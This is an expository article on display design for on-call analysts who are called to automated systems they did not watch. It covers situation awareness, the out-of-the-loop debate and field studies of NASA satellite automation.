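# Display design for on-call analysts who intervene in automation they did not monitor

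## Watching a system and being called to it

Automation runs chemical plants, power stations, spacecraft and large internet services for hours or days at a stretch, but people still have to deal with the faults it cannot handle. Some organisations keep a person at the controls to watch the system, while others let it run unattended and call someone when something goes wrong. Display design for on-call analysts deals with the person who is called, who must make sense of hours of operation that nobody saw before they can act.

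Suppose the level in a storage tank starts to fall at four in the morning. At one plant, a woman has been in the control room since ten the previous evening. She remembers that a feed pump tripped at midnight, that the automation switched to the spare, and that the spare has been running hot. At another plant of the same design, the control room is empty, and a man at home is woken by a page (an automatic alert on his phone) that reads "low level, tank 3". He may know the plant better than she does, but he doesn't know that the pump tripped or that the spare has been running hot.

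The woman is a *supervisory-control operator*, who directs and continuously monitors an automated system and can step in while it runs. The man is an *on-call analyst*, who was not monitoring the automation and has to assess and correct it when called. The hours before his phone rang are an *unobserved run*, and everything the plant stored about them (measurements, commands, alarms, messages, the automation's own notes) is the *run record*. He has to use this record to learn what an operator would already know from monitoring the system.

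### Supervisory control and situation awareness

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the term "supervisory control" to an analogy with office management. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer replaces the staff. In the strict sense, a person sets the computer's starting conditions, adjusts it occasionally and receives information from it, while the computer closes the control loop by reading the sensors and acting on the equipment without waiting for the person. The report's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses a button to override the automatic closing of the doors.

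Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's work into five functions:

- *Planning* is deciding what the computer should do and when to shut it down.
- *Teaching* (Sheridan and Hennessy call it instructing) is programming that plan into the computer.
- *Monitoring* is watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments to its target values.
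- *Intervening* is breaking into the automatic loop to stop a task, start another or take emergency action.
- *Learning* is drawing from experience whatever will improve the next plan.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army study of air defence, describes how Sheridan arranges these functions in three nested loops. Monitoring leads back to more monitoring, in short cycles. Intervention leads back to teaching, because a person who intervenes usually has to give the machine a new goal. Learning leads back to planning, over the longest interval.

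An on-call analyst enters this cycle at intervention, without having done the monitoring. He may well have done the planning and the teaching, sometimes more thoroughly than any operator. Google's *On-Call* notes that many of the company's software developers are on call for services that their own teams build. The analyst can therefore know the system very well and still know nothing about the current run when he is called.

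*Situation awareness* is researchers' term for knowledge of the run that is good enough to act on. Hawley and colleagues take their definition from Mica Endsley, who distinguished three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen in the near future. For the tank, perception is seeing that the level has dropped by a tenth in twenty minutes. Comprehension is recognising that the spare pump is failing and that demand has not risen. Projection is working out that the tank will run dry at about twenty past seven if the level keeps falling at that rate. *Situation assessment* is the process of reaching this awareness. The operator has been doing it on and off all night, but the analyst starts only when he opens the display. His *assessment time* runs from then until he chooses an action.

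Hawley and colleagues divide the problems of supervisory control into loss of situation awareness and decay of skill. A person who lacks the awareness or skill needed to take over from automation is commonly described as *out of the loop*. The term clearly applies to an operator whose attention has drifted from a system she was supposed to watch, but it is debatable whether it also applies to someone who was never assigned to watch it.

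### Bainbridge on the tasks that automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) distinguishes monitoring an automatic system from taking it over. It describes a designer who considers human operators unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates as much as possible and leaves the operators an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought about supporting. An operator must monitor the system and, if it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced. That person is an early version of the on-call analyst, with the advantage that the operator has been watching the system and can brief them.

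Automation erodes the manual skill and process knowledge that operators need to take over. An experienced process operator moving a plant to a new output level uses as few actions as possible, and the output reaches its target smoothly. An inexperienced operator overshoots, and the output oscillates around the target. Physical skill fades with disuse, so an expert who has only monitored for a year may perform like a novice and struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. Operators also need long-term knowledge of how the process behaves, which people build up by using it and retrieve easily only if they use it often.

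The remaining requirement matters most for on-call work. Bainbridge observes that an operator in control of a plant keeps in his head the results of his earlier predictions and decisions about it, rather than raw readings, and will need those results for the next ones. This picture takes time to form, so operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A person who must act at once therefore does so on minimum information, and can draw on a wide knowledge of the plant only after he has had time to check and think. Bainbridge was writing about operators who were already in the control room. Applying the point to on-call analysts is an inference, though a short one, since they begin with no picture at all. She did extend her point about skill to people who are called in, noting that the supervisor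 whom the operator calls will be no better able to take over if he has not kept up his own knowledge and practice.

Bainbridge's account of monitoring, however, narrows the gap between the two roles. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The woman who has been in the control room since ten o'clock therefore cannot have watched effectively the whole time, and Bainbridge concludes that automatic alarms must detect the faults. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it, so that no trend is visible until it is beyond control. A slow fault of this sort may surprise the operator almost as much as the analyst. Her main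 advantage is that she knows about the events she did notice, such as the pump that tripped at midnight.

### The two roles compared

| | Supervisory-control operator | On-call analyst |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of the run at the moment of intervention** | Recent events, her own commands and some idea of what comes next, with gaps where attention lapsed | The alert, anything he picked up from earlier checks, and the run record once he opens it |
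| **Expectation** | Normal running will continue | Something has failed, and probably what failed last time |
| **How the problem comes to light** | An alarm, or her own eye on the readings | An automatic page, a colleague who escalates, or his own check from a distance |
| **Time pressure** | The speed of the process sets the limit, from seconds upwards | The same limit, less the time he needs to wake and log in or travel |
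| **Typical errors** | Missing a slow change, trusting the automation too long, clumsy manual control after disuse | Assuming the usual cause, acting from habit before checking, missing a recent change |

The evidence for the operator's errors is the stronger of the two. Besides Bainbridge's argument from vigilance, Hawley and colleagues cite research on *automation bias*, in which people who rely on automated decisions pay less attention to information that contradicts them. They also describe Patriot missile batteries that worked automatically while an operator monitored them in the two Gulf wars. The batteries hit incoming missiles, but they also engaged friendly forces unacceptably often because the system misclassified tracks, and the operators did not always catch these errors.

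The best source on the analyst's errors is practitioners' advice. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter by the company's site reliability engineers (the staff who keep its services running), describes an alert that pages for the fourth time in a week after an outside system set off the previous three. The engineer is strongly tempted to assume the same cause again. The chapter adds that stress pushes people towards quick, habitual responses, which can be disastrous when the habit does not fit the case. These warnings draw on general psychology and the company's experience, and the chapter includes no experiment comparing analysts with people who had been monitoring. The contrast in expectations is also an inference from the two jobs, but it is plausible. The analyst already knows from the page that something is wrong, so the risk is that he decides too early what the problem is.

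Google usually expects on-call engineers to respond within 5 minutes for user-facing services and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. *Tier 2 On-Call*, from the software company GitLab's handbook, requires specialists to acknowledge a page within 15 minutes and be back at their desks shortly afterwards. Google explains its 5-minute limit with the example of a service that must be available 99.99 per cent of the time, and so can be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter. To keep one outage within those 13 minutes, an engineer who takes the full 5 minutes to respond must assess and repair the fault in the remaining 8, whereas an operator already at the console would have all 13.

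The analyst also arrives when the work is at its heaviest. Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, describe how a fault spreads through connected equipment and sets off further disturbances, so that there is more to monitor, more explanations to weigh and more people to inform at the same time. In their example, a controller noticed an unexpected drop in the hydraulic fluid of an auxiliary power unit several minutes into a space shuttle's ascent. The team recognised a leak, calculated that its rate was below the limit for aborting the flight, and let the shuttle continue into orbit. They then changed the order in which the crew would shut down the power units so that they could learn more about the fault. More specialists joined later for the long work of revising the mission plan. The people already watching had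 to decide whether to abort, since nobody could have travelled in and caught up during the ascent.

### Why organisations choose on-call staffing

Patterson and Woods, in *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, report growing interest in nuclear power, industrial process control and mission control in having fewer people present during normal operations. Part of the reason is cost. Bruno Sousa, operations manager for the European Space Agency's Cluster satellites, points out that unattended operation lets the same staff look after more spacecraft.

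By a rough calculation, keeping people on call takes much less staff time than having them watch a system continuously. Filling one control-room seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four people on 40-hour weeks before allowing for holidays and sickness, so two seats need more than eight people. Google keeps two engineers on call at any time, a primary and a secondary, from a single-site team of at least eight, and limits on-call duty to a quarter of each engineer's time. This duty takes up the working time of about two people. The true difference is smaller because Google compensates out-of-hours duty with money or time off, but it is still large. The engineers also spend at least half their time on projects that improve the service.

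The need for expertise is another reason to call analysts in rather than have them watch. GitLab's *Understanding the Basics* compares its on-call arrangement to hospital triage. A first responder takes every alert and judges how serious it is, and a specialist who knows one service in depth comes in only when the problem requires it. Having a specialist for every service watch a screen all night would waste the time of nearly all of them. Bainbridge's half-hour limit also means that an organisation paying for continuous attention will not get it. Night work also damages health, and where a service is large enough, Google prefers to split a team between distant sites so that each covers its own daytime.

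Analysts who work with a system only when called to it lose skill. Google warns that engineers who are out of touch with a running service for long become overconfident or underconfident, and discover the gaps in their knowledge only during an incident. It therefore sizes its teams so that everyone is on call at least once or twice a quarter, and runs exercises in between. Bainbridge had similarly concluded about process plants that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training that person.

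### Cases between the two roles

Many jobs combine watching a system with being called to it. For example, one operator may oversee a dozen remotely operated ships. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the general structure, in which one supervisor and one computer serve many lower-level control systems, and add that the supervisor cannot be aware of every event at once. If the operator has spent the past hour on a ship with engine trouble and another ship raises an alarm, she comes to the second ship much as an on-call analyst would. She is awake, at her desk and familiar with the voyage plan, but she has not observed that ship for the past hour. Her role towards each vessel depends on where her attention has been, and a display designed only for continuous watching will not give her the support she needs for the vessels she has not been watching.

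A worker who takes over at a shift change has not been watching the system either, but can question a colleague who has. Patterson and Woods observed sixteen such handovers during a single shuttle mission. According to *Uniting Computers, People at Mission Control* (1998), an Ohio State University news release on the research, the shifts overlapped by an hour, but the incoming controllers spent only about five minutes questioning their colleagues. They read the logs first and then asked open questions such as "What's going on?" The answers included information that a list of readings lacks, for instance that an event had occurred and nobody yet knew why. In the release's hypothetical example, a computer could give an incoming worker the current cabin pressure, but not an assessment of whether it had been fluctuating oddly.

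These controllers had also been checking on the mission while off duty. Woods and Patterson report that on-call shuttle staff did the same, building up an understanding of the mission before anything went wrong. Lessons from mission control therefore come from people who were better prepared than an engineer woken by a page. Even so, Patterson and Woods found that a missing update could leave a controller unprepared. An analyst with no colleague to ask is even more likely to be unprepared, because the whole update has to come from the run record.

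An engineer who opens the record of an overnight job the next morning, after the job has ended, is further along the scale. Like the on-call analyst, she saw none of the run, but she can't alter it as the analyst can. Her task is to decide whether to accept the result, undo its effects or change the system before the next run.

### Intervening in a live process and repairing afterwards

A live process keeps changing while the analyst reads about it. Some options expire, so a correct diagnosis can come too late to be of much use, for example after a tank has run dry. The analyst's own actions also make the evidence harder to interpret. One burden of a developing incident that Woods and Patterson list is separating the fault's effects from those of attempts to correct it. Once the run has ended, the evidence no longer changes. An engineer can reread the record, test an explanation against it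 and consult whoever wrote the software, although the damage may by then be beyond repair.

Bainbridge matched the response to the speed of the failure. When a process can fail within seconds, as a pressurised-water reactor can, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. When failure is somewhat slower, operators can delay it with actions they have practised until they are second nature. When the process can safely be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. On-call analysts can help only towards the slow end of this range, and they must respond within the time that the process can safely be left.

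A single incident often contains both kinds of work. On call one Sunday, Sousa saw from home that the automation had abandoned a satellite's data download, so he drove in and restarted the download by hand during the same radio contact. He needed to know what had stopped and whether he could still restart it. The cause could wait, and was not found until some days later. Similarly, at Google, the urgent part of an outage may have to end within minutes, while the whole incident, including finding the root cause, fixing bugs and writing a review, takes six hours on average.

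Bainbridge recommends that the automation shut a process down unaided where doing so is simple and cheap. The analyst can then take the time to find out why it stopped before restarting it. Where stopping is dangerous or expensive, as with an aircraft in flight, somebody has to keep the process stable while its condition is still unclear.

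## Whether "out of the loop" describes both roles

Since the 1970s, researchers have studied people who hand control to automation, and they usually describe those people as "out of the loop". In the best-known experiments, participants sat in front of a working display the whole time. If the term also fits an on-call analyst who was asleep while the automation ran, designers can borrow the remedies from this research. If it fits only in part, some of those remedies will not help.

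### Definitions of the loop

The "loop" in "out of the loop" probably comes from the engineering term "control loop". *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) traces one of the earliest uses of the phrase to a 1972 patent on aircraft control, in which a computer could direct the planes and leave the controller out of the loop. Some later authors use the phrase to mean that a person no longer works the controls, while others mean that the person has stopped paying attention, perhaps through distraction or daydreaming.

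Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, gave one of the first formal accounts of being out of the loop. They place three kinds of worker out of the loop because none has direct, real-time control of the process. A supervisor watches a computer controller, agrees or disagrees with what it does, and takes over when it makes a mistake. A monitor scans displays for a critical event, such as a temperature passing its limit. A passive information processor follows the actions of another controller, human or computer, and accepts or rejects them. By this definition, the woman in the control room is out of the loop even when she is watching closely. The man at home also lacks direct control, so he is out of the loop too, but he fits none of the three descriptions because they all involve watching the process in some way.

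Merat and colleagues, a working group of researchers and car makers from Europe, North America and Japan, found that they disagreed among themselves about what the loop was. They settled on definitions for driving that depend on both control and monitoring:

- *In the loop*: the driver is in physical control of the vehicle and is monitoring the driving situation.
- *On the loop*: the driver is not in physical control but is monitoring the driving situation.
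- *Out of the loop*: the driver is not monitoring the driving situation, whether or not he is in physical control.

The group regards these as levels of engagement along a continuum. To monitor, the driver must look and also understand what is happening and how it will develop. If we apply these definitions to the storage tank, the woman is on the loop for most of the night and out of it whenever her attention lapses. The man is out of the loop all night, and he remains so when he first opens the display because he doesn't yet understand the readings. If he restarts a pump from his phone before reading anything, he is controlling the plant while still out of the loop.

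### Six proposed causes

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, describe operators who struggle to take over when automation fails because they have lost skill and situation awareness. They suggest this loss comes from lapses of vigilance, over-trust, a shift from active to passive processing, and a change in the feedback operators receive. Kaber and Endsley instead treat lapses of vigilance, over-trust, lost awareness and decayed skill as consequences of removing the operator from control. Neither list includes the analyst's most obvious problem, which is not knowing what happened before they were called in.

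Lapses of vigilance affect only a person who is supposed to be watching. Kaber and Endsley define them as failures to attend to critical events, usually after prolonged monitoring. The analyst at home missed the pump trip at midnight, but this was not a lapse of vigilance because nobody had asked him to watch. In a set of slides on automation, Endsley divides the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that the system has failed and understanding its state. If the alarm works, a page alerts the analyst to the failure, but he still has to do all the work of understanding the system's state. He becomes prone to lapses of vigilance only if he stays at the screen after the repair to see whether it holds.

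Over-trust can affect both the operator and the analyst. An operator who trusts the automation too much checks less than she should. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed on take-off at Detroit in 1987 with its flaps and slats wrongly set, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew relied on an automatic warning system, which had failed, and did not check the settings themselves. An analyst cannot check during the run, but he can trust the automation too much afterwards. If its notes give "sensor fault" as the reason for a low reading, he may accept the explanation without comparing the reading with another sensor's. This is an inference from how over-trust works in operators. The Detroit crew made the same kind of mistake when they took the absence of a warning as evidence that the settings were right.

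Endsley and Kiris consider passive processing the most likely cause. A person who decides what to do next has to work out the state of the system, whereas a person who only watches someone else's decisions can follow them without building the same understanding. The analyst processes nothing during a run he doesn't observe, so passive processing cannot explain his ignorance of that run. It can affect him once he starts reading the run record. He is working actively if he searches the record and tests explanations against it. If the display shows him a finished diagnosis and a button to approve it, he is in the position of Kaber and Endsley's passive information processor, who accepts or rejects what another controller has done.

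Poor feedback affects both roles. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific in which an engine failed gradually. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not know about the failure until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that the interface is to blame in such cases because it gives the crew an incomplete picture of what the automation is doing. An analyst using such an interface has the same problem, and if the system does not store the automation's corrections, he cannot recover them later. If it does, he may have an advantage over the operator, because a correction that grows too slowly to notice live can be obvious on a graph of the whole night.

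Merat and colleagues describe a driver in the loop as "perceiving the past, comprehending the present and predicting the future". The analyst starts with no knowledge of the past, while the operator is missing only the periods when her attention lapsed or she was busy with other equipment. The difference is one of degree, but it is large. The operator can usually connect a new alarm to something she remembers, such as the pump trip, but the analyst has to discover that there was a pump trip before he can connect anything to it.

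Skill decays through lack of practice, which has little to do with who was monitoring the automation when it failed. Bainbridge and Google both warn that this can affect operators and on-call staff alike. A specialist who repairs similar faults every week may be more skilled than either. Decayed skill is also the hardest cause to study in a short experiment, because skill takes much longer to decay than the experiment lasts.

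### Experiments on people who watch

Endsley and Kiris tested the concept by automating a navigation task with an expert system, which recommends decisions from stored rules, and then making the system fail. Participants with low situation awareness took longer to reach decisions after the failure. The amount of control people kept while using the system affected how much awareness they lost. The experiment supports passive processing as a cause of trouble in people who are watching, because the participants who did worse had been present during the automated period. It did not include anyone who arrived only when the system failed.

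Kaber and Endsley divided a control task into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They assigned each function to the person, the computer or both, which gave ten levels of automation, from manual control to full automation. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), designers had traditionally assigned each task to either a person or a machine. The intermediate levels were an attempt to keep people involved.

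Thirty university students worked on a simulation in which coloured boxes of various sizes moved towards the centre of a screen. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for those that reached the centre, and there were always too many boxes to eliminate. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times, at random moments, and the student had to control the task by hand for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked questions to test the student's perception, comprehension and projection of its state.

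The students dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped to carry them out. At one of these levels of automation, batch processing, the student queued boxes in advance and the computer worked through the queue. The students performed considerably better than under manual control while the automation worked, but when it failed they were slow to recover and then dealt with fewer boxes by hand. Recovery was also poor at a much higher level, automated decision making, where boxes were again queued in advance. Kaber and Endsley suggest that planning ahead drew the students' attention away from what was happening at the time, including that the computer had stopped.

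The awareness results are harder to reconcile with the idea that removal from control causes ignorance. The levels differed only on comprehension, and students understood the task best at four levels where the computer selected options or shared in selecting them. One of the four was full automation, in which the student had nothing to do. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to workload, since students with fewer decisions to make had more time to take in what was on the screen. Automated decision making was also among the four, even though its students recovered poorly, so a person can evidently understand a situation and still be slow to take it over.

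These findings rest on only sixty failure trials, two for each of thirty students, or an average of six at each of the ten levels. Ten minutes is also far short of the half-hour after which Bainbridge expected attention to fail, and too short for skill to decay. The experiment is therefore most informative about how a person divides attention between planning and watching. Full automation was the condition closest to on-call work, but those students could see the whole run, and their good comprehension probably depended on that.

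Two other experiments bear on whether involvement helps people who watch. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with partial and full automation of a pilot's task. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target while the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Responses to a monitoring task were faster under partial than under full automation, which suggests that keeping one important decision kept the pilot more alert. In *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, thirty people ran a control simulation while watching a separate gauge. The experimenters varied the share of time the automation was on, from none to all, and how much of the work it took over (the level of automation). The share of time affected situation awareness much less than the level of automation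 did. Giving an operator regular spells of manual control may therefore do less for her awareness than changing what she does while the automation is on.

### The dispute over realistic work

Christopher Wickens and his colleagues give the name *lumberjack effect* to the trade-off that appeared with batch processing: the higher the tree, the harder it falls. According to this model, more automation improves performance and lightens workload while the automation works, but performance suffers more when it fails, because the operator has lost situation awareness. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, cite their own meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of 18 earlier studies, which found this pattern overall. ("DOA" is degree of automation.)

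Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the pattern comes mostly from students doing laboratory tasks after a few hours of training. Only four of the 18 studies included participants who were not students. One of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Another tested air traffic controllers and found no relation between the degree of automation and performance, workload or awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the model may help designers of simple work environments, but that little evidence supports it for complex ones.

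*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant. The crews worked manually and with three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Their situation awareness rose as the automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts, and the automation had no measurable effect on how well they handled failures.

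Wickens and colleagues dispute nearly every step from these results to the conclusion. In the experiment, a valve failed to close, but the procedure system kept working. A more automated aid that keeps working might well help a crew manage a plant fault, so the result does not show what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. With only eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a real difference, and it did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance during failures. The crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems followed the predicted trend, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.

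The objection about awareness matters most for on-call work. The crews rated the importance of various plant parameters, but Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. A good score may therefore reflect general knowledge of the plant. The man at home would probably score well because he knows the plant thoroughly, even though he doesn't know what happened overnight. A measure that gave him the same score as the woman in the control room would miss the main difference between their roles.

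Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they reviewed three aviation safety events to show that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly. Their point is a good one for on-call systems, because the narrow definition excludes just the sort of event that brings an analyst in. The falling tank level, much like the valve in the simulator, is a fault in the plant that the automation could not handle, so on that definition no automation has failed. Wickens and colleagues are still right that the nuclear experiment is a weak test of their model, and they also accept that the meta-analysis lacked real operators doing complex work. Whether more automation worsens failure handling in such settings is unsettled.

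The answer would change how far apart the two roles are, but it would not show how an analyst performs, because the crews were in the control room throughout. If the lumberjack model holds in real plants, an operator who watches highly automated equipment gradually loses track of its state and comes closer to the analyst's position. If Jamieson and Skraaning are right, experienced crews maintain or even improve their awareness of that state, so an organisation that replaces them with on-call staff loses more.

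### Three positions on the on-call analyst

One position is that the term covers anyone removed from control. Kaber and Endsley hold this position for the three roles they describe, and their reasoning extends to a person who is absent. Merat and colleagues' definition of "out of the loop" fits the analyst even more directly, since he neither controls nor monitors. They also quote an international working group's definition of a driver who is "not immediately aware" of the situation because he is not monitoring, deciding or giving input. That wording does not require the driver to have been aware earlier. The position is useful in practice because both the inattentive operator and the analyst must take control without a current picture of the process, and a wrong action does equal harm whichever of them takes it. It also avoids drawing an arbitrary line through mixed jobs, such as that of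 the operator with a dozen ships.

On a narrower reading, "out of the loop" describes a loss. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* defines "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" as a loss of situation awareness and manual skills, and Endsley and Kiris also write of loss. Neither source concludes that the term misdescribes on-call analysts, so the following argument is a reconstruction. On-call analysts never had any awareness of the run, so they cannot have lost it. Saying that they have lost it implies that they should have been watching, and encourages designers to ask how to keep their attention on automation they were never meant to monitor. It also suggests that they need to update an earlier understanding of the run, when they must build one from nothing.

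Merat and colleagues lend this reading some support. They regard out-of-the-loop problems as relevant only when the manufacturer intends a person to control or supervise the system, or when a driver is moving into or out of such a mode. When the driver need only be ready to answer a take-over request, they say the design intentionally takes the driver out of the loop, though in practice the driver may have to keep monitoring to be ready. An organisation that lets its on-call analysts sleep until they are phoned has chosen to do without that monitoring.

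The remaining position is that "out of the loop" fits some causes and not others. This is also a reconstruction, based on the separate causes that Endsley and Kiris list and on Endsley's distinction between detecting a failure and understanding it. On this view, decayed skill and poor feedback are out-of-the-loop problems for both roles, lapses of vigilance are the operator's problem, and missing history is mainly the analyst's problem and needs its own name. This makes the vocabulary less convenient, but it has the benefit of requiring designers to say which cause a proposed feature is meant to address.

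### What the remedies can do for each role

Most remedies for the operator's problem work during the run, when the analyst is not there, so they are unlikely to help him. This suggests that the analyst's problem is different from the operator's.

| Remedy | Operator who is monitoring | On-call analyst |
|---|---|---|
| **Intermediate automation** | Can keep her involved in decisions, though advance queuing can slow recovery | Cannot involve him in decisions made before the call |
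| **A more engaging monitoring task** | Can hold her attention | Has no effect, since he is not monitoring |
| **Checking the person's attention** | Can show that she has drifted | Can show only that he is awake and has received the call |
| **Practice in manual control** | Maintains skill | Maintains skill, but tells him nothing about this run |
| **Clearer display of the automation's state** | Helps her notice and understand changes as they occur | Shows him the present state, but not how it came about |
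| **Display of significant past changes** | Fills gaps in what she noticed | Supplies the history he lacks |

The clearest case is intermediate automation, which Kaber and Endsley recommend because it keeps a person involved in controlling the process. To give the analyst the same benefit, the plant would have to call him during the night, perhaps every hour, to choose between options. He would then be an operator working remotely, and the organisation would lose most of what it gained by leaving the plant unattended. He would still miss whatever happened between calls, so he would also need a history of those intervals.

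Checking attention fails for a similar reason. Merat and colleagues consider sensors that track a driver's state useful when the driver must supervise the automation. When the driver has no such duty, the sensors can verify only that he is present and able to notice an alert. Similarly, an on-call system that requires an engineer to acknowledge a page can confirm that someone has received it, but not that they understand it.

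Practice and better feedback help the analyst as well as the operator, which counts against the strict version of the view that "out of the loop" names a loss. The analyst can also lose skill, and an interface that hides the automation's behaviour obstructs both of them. But even a highly skilled analyst with a perfectly clear display of the present state would not know that a pump had tripped at midnight or how long the spare had been running hot. This is a reason to treat the causes separately. "Out of the loop" accurately describes the analyst's position when the phone rings, but it is a poor guide to what his display should contain.

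Merat and colleagues call for more research on how quickly someone out of the loop can take safe control. They want studies of whether a driver can move from out of the loop to in the loop without first spending time on the loop, which is the move an on-call analyst has to make. Bainbridge's operators spent a quarter to half an hour in the control room before taking over, while a colleague was at the controls, which gives a rough idea of how much preparation the analyst misses.

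## Evidence from satellites controlled without staff

In the 1990s, NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center tried to leave control of a scientific satellite to software that would page an operator when it failed. Georgia Tech researchers watched the software at work, then designed and tested a replacement. In one experiment, satellite controllers had to explain automated runs that had supposedly taken place without them, which is close to an on-call analyst's task. *Intelligent Command and Control Systems For Satellite Ground Operations* (Mitchell, 1999) describes the whole programme.

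### Genie and the unstaffed shift

The satellite was SAMPEX, the Solar, Anomalous and Magnetospheric Particle Explorer. Its controllers worked in *passes*, the short periods when a satellite is in view of a ground station and can exchange data with it. NASA initially funded SAMPEX for 18 months but kept it going because it was still returning useful data. NASA then began requiring missions to cut operating costs by 70 per cent once their initial funding ran out. Most of those costs were for staff, so missions had to control passes with very few people or none.

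*Spacecraft control center automation using the generic inferential executor (GENIE)* (Hartley, Luczak and Stump, 1996) describes Genie, Goddard's tool for writing pass scripts. A script template encodes the tasks that the flight team would carry out during a pass, and staff add the data for a particular pass. Animated displays show the pass's progress.

Goddard first used Genie on SAMPEX in 1994, hoping to eliminate the night shift and later to leave whole weekends unstaffed. This was called "lights-out" control, a term already used for car factories that ran without workers. If an error occurred, the system would page an operator, who would evaluate the problem remotely. NASA's *SMOC Lights-Out Operations Requirements*, written for its IMAGE satellite, describes a similar division of work. Software handles unattended passes and sends non-critical commands at agreed times, and a pager alerts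 the controllers to hazardous conditions.

### What the field studies found

A Georgia Tech researcher observed 19 SAMPEX control sessions in February 1996. The researcher took notes on problems as they occurred, saved the event logs from Genie and the system it controlled, and afterwards asked the operators to explain what had happened. Somebody had to intervene in real time on every pass. This shocked NASA, which was still developing Genie and wanted to know whether the findings would hold. The researcher returned in June 1997 and observed 18 more passes. The operators had gained more than a year of experience with Genie since the first study, but the results were much the same.

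Operators chose to run 7 of the 37 passes without Genie because of limitations they saw in it, 11 with Genie in advisory mode, and 19 with it fully automatic. Mitchell reports no significant difference between the problems in the two studies, but each had fewer than twenty passes, so only a large difference would have shown up. She concludes that Genie's structure made it unreliable and *brittle*, meaning that it coped badly with conditions its designers had not expected. She also credits it as the first system of its kind, which gave later designers something to improve on.

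The researchers sorted the problems into seven categories and drew five design features from them. The last column of the table is an inference about what each feature could do for an on-call analyst.

| Design feature | Problems that led to it | Possible benefit to an on-call analyst |
|---|---|---|
| **Robustness** | Links between the automation and the control system; limits on what the automation could do; operators' reasons for not using Genie | Fewer calls |
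| **Rules and reasoning that people can inspect and easily modify** | Anomalies in the automation itself | He can find out why the automation acted as it did, and correct it |
| **Easy correction of operators' wrong input** | Recovery from operator error | He can undo a mistake made when half awake |
| **Support for testing** | Coordination of tasks | He can try out a repair before the next unattended run |
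| **Standard software engineering practice** | Inflexible automation; limits of the computing environment | Fewer calls about ordinary software faults |

These studies are good evidence that automation like Genie needs people, but they don't show how well on-call staff perform, because the operators were present throughout. Stepping in was easy for those operators, so they may have intervened in some cases where Genie would have recovered by itself. Genie had full control on only 19 of the 37 passes, so at most 19 can count as failures of full automation.

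How often analysts have to intervene matters a great deal for staffing. If every satellite pass during the night led to a page, the on-call analyst would in effect be working the night shift from home, without the control room's equipment or a colleague to ask.

### How AutoPass works

AutoPass, Georgia Tech's replacement, had the same control functions as Genie but used the *operator function model* instead of a script. This model, which researchers had developed over almost two decades, describes how operators do their work. It breaks broad activities down into smaller ones, ending in single actions. These may be physical (typing a command), perceptual (reading a value) or cognitive (comparing two values).

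The model allows several activities at once, as is usual in a control room. It also leaves some choices open at the lower levels, because operators rarely follow the exact sequence in the manual. Mitchell attributes much of the brittleness of systems such as Genie to their lack of this flexibility.

A program called OFMspert turns the model into working software. It keeps *state variables*, which hold basic facts about the system, and *derived variables*, which combine those facts into something an operator would want to know. Mitchell's example concerns commands that fail to reach the spacecraft. With invented numbers, it works like this:

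1. One state variable holds the number of commands that AutoPass has sent, say 40. Another holds the number that the spacecraft has received, say 39.
2. A derived variable called *commandCountInvalid* compares the two. Because they differ, it becomes true.
3. This triggers a troubleshooting activity, the same one that operators commonly use to find out why the counts do not match.
4. AutoPass works through the checks and workarounds in that activity, and tries to complete the original task despite the failure.

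A script without a step for a missing command could only stop or carry on. AutoPass should therefore need to call someone less often. Its behaviour should also be easier to explain afterwards, if the run record shows the condition it detected and the activity it started in response. A controller who has often compared the two counts by hand will recognise both the condition and the activity, but would learn much less from a record showing only that step 14 of a script did not finish. The researchers hypothesised that operators, and not only software engineers, would be able to understand why the automation had failed and suggest how to repair it.

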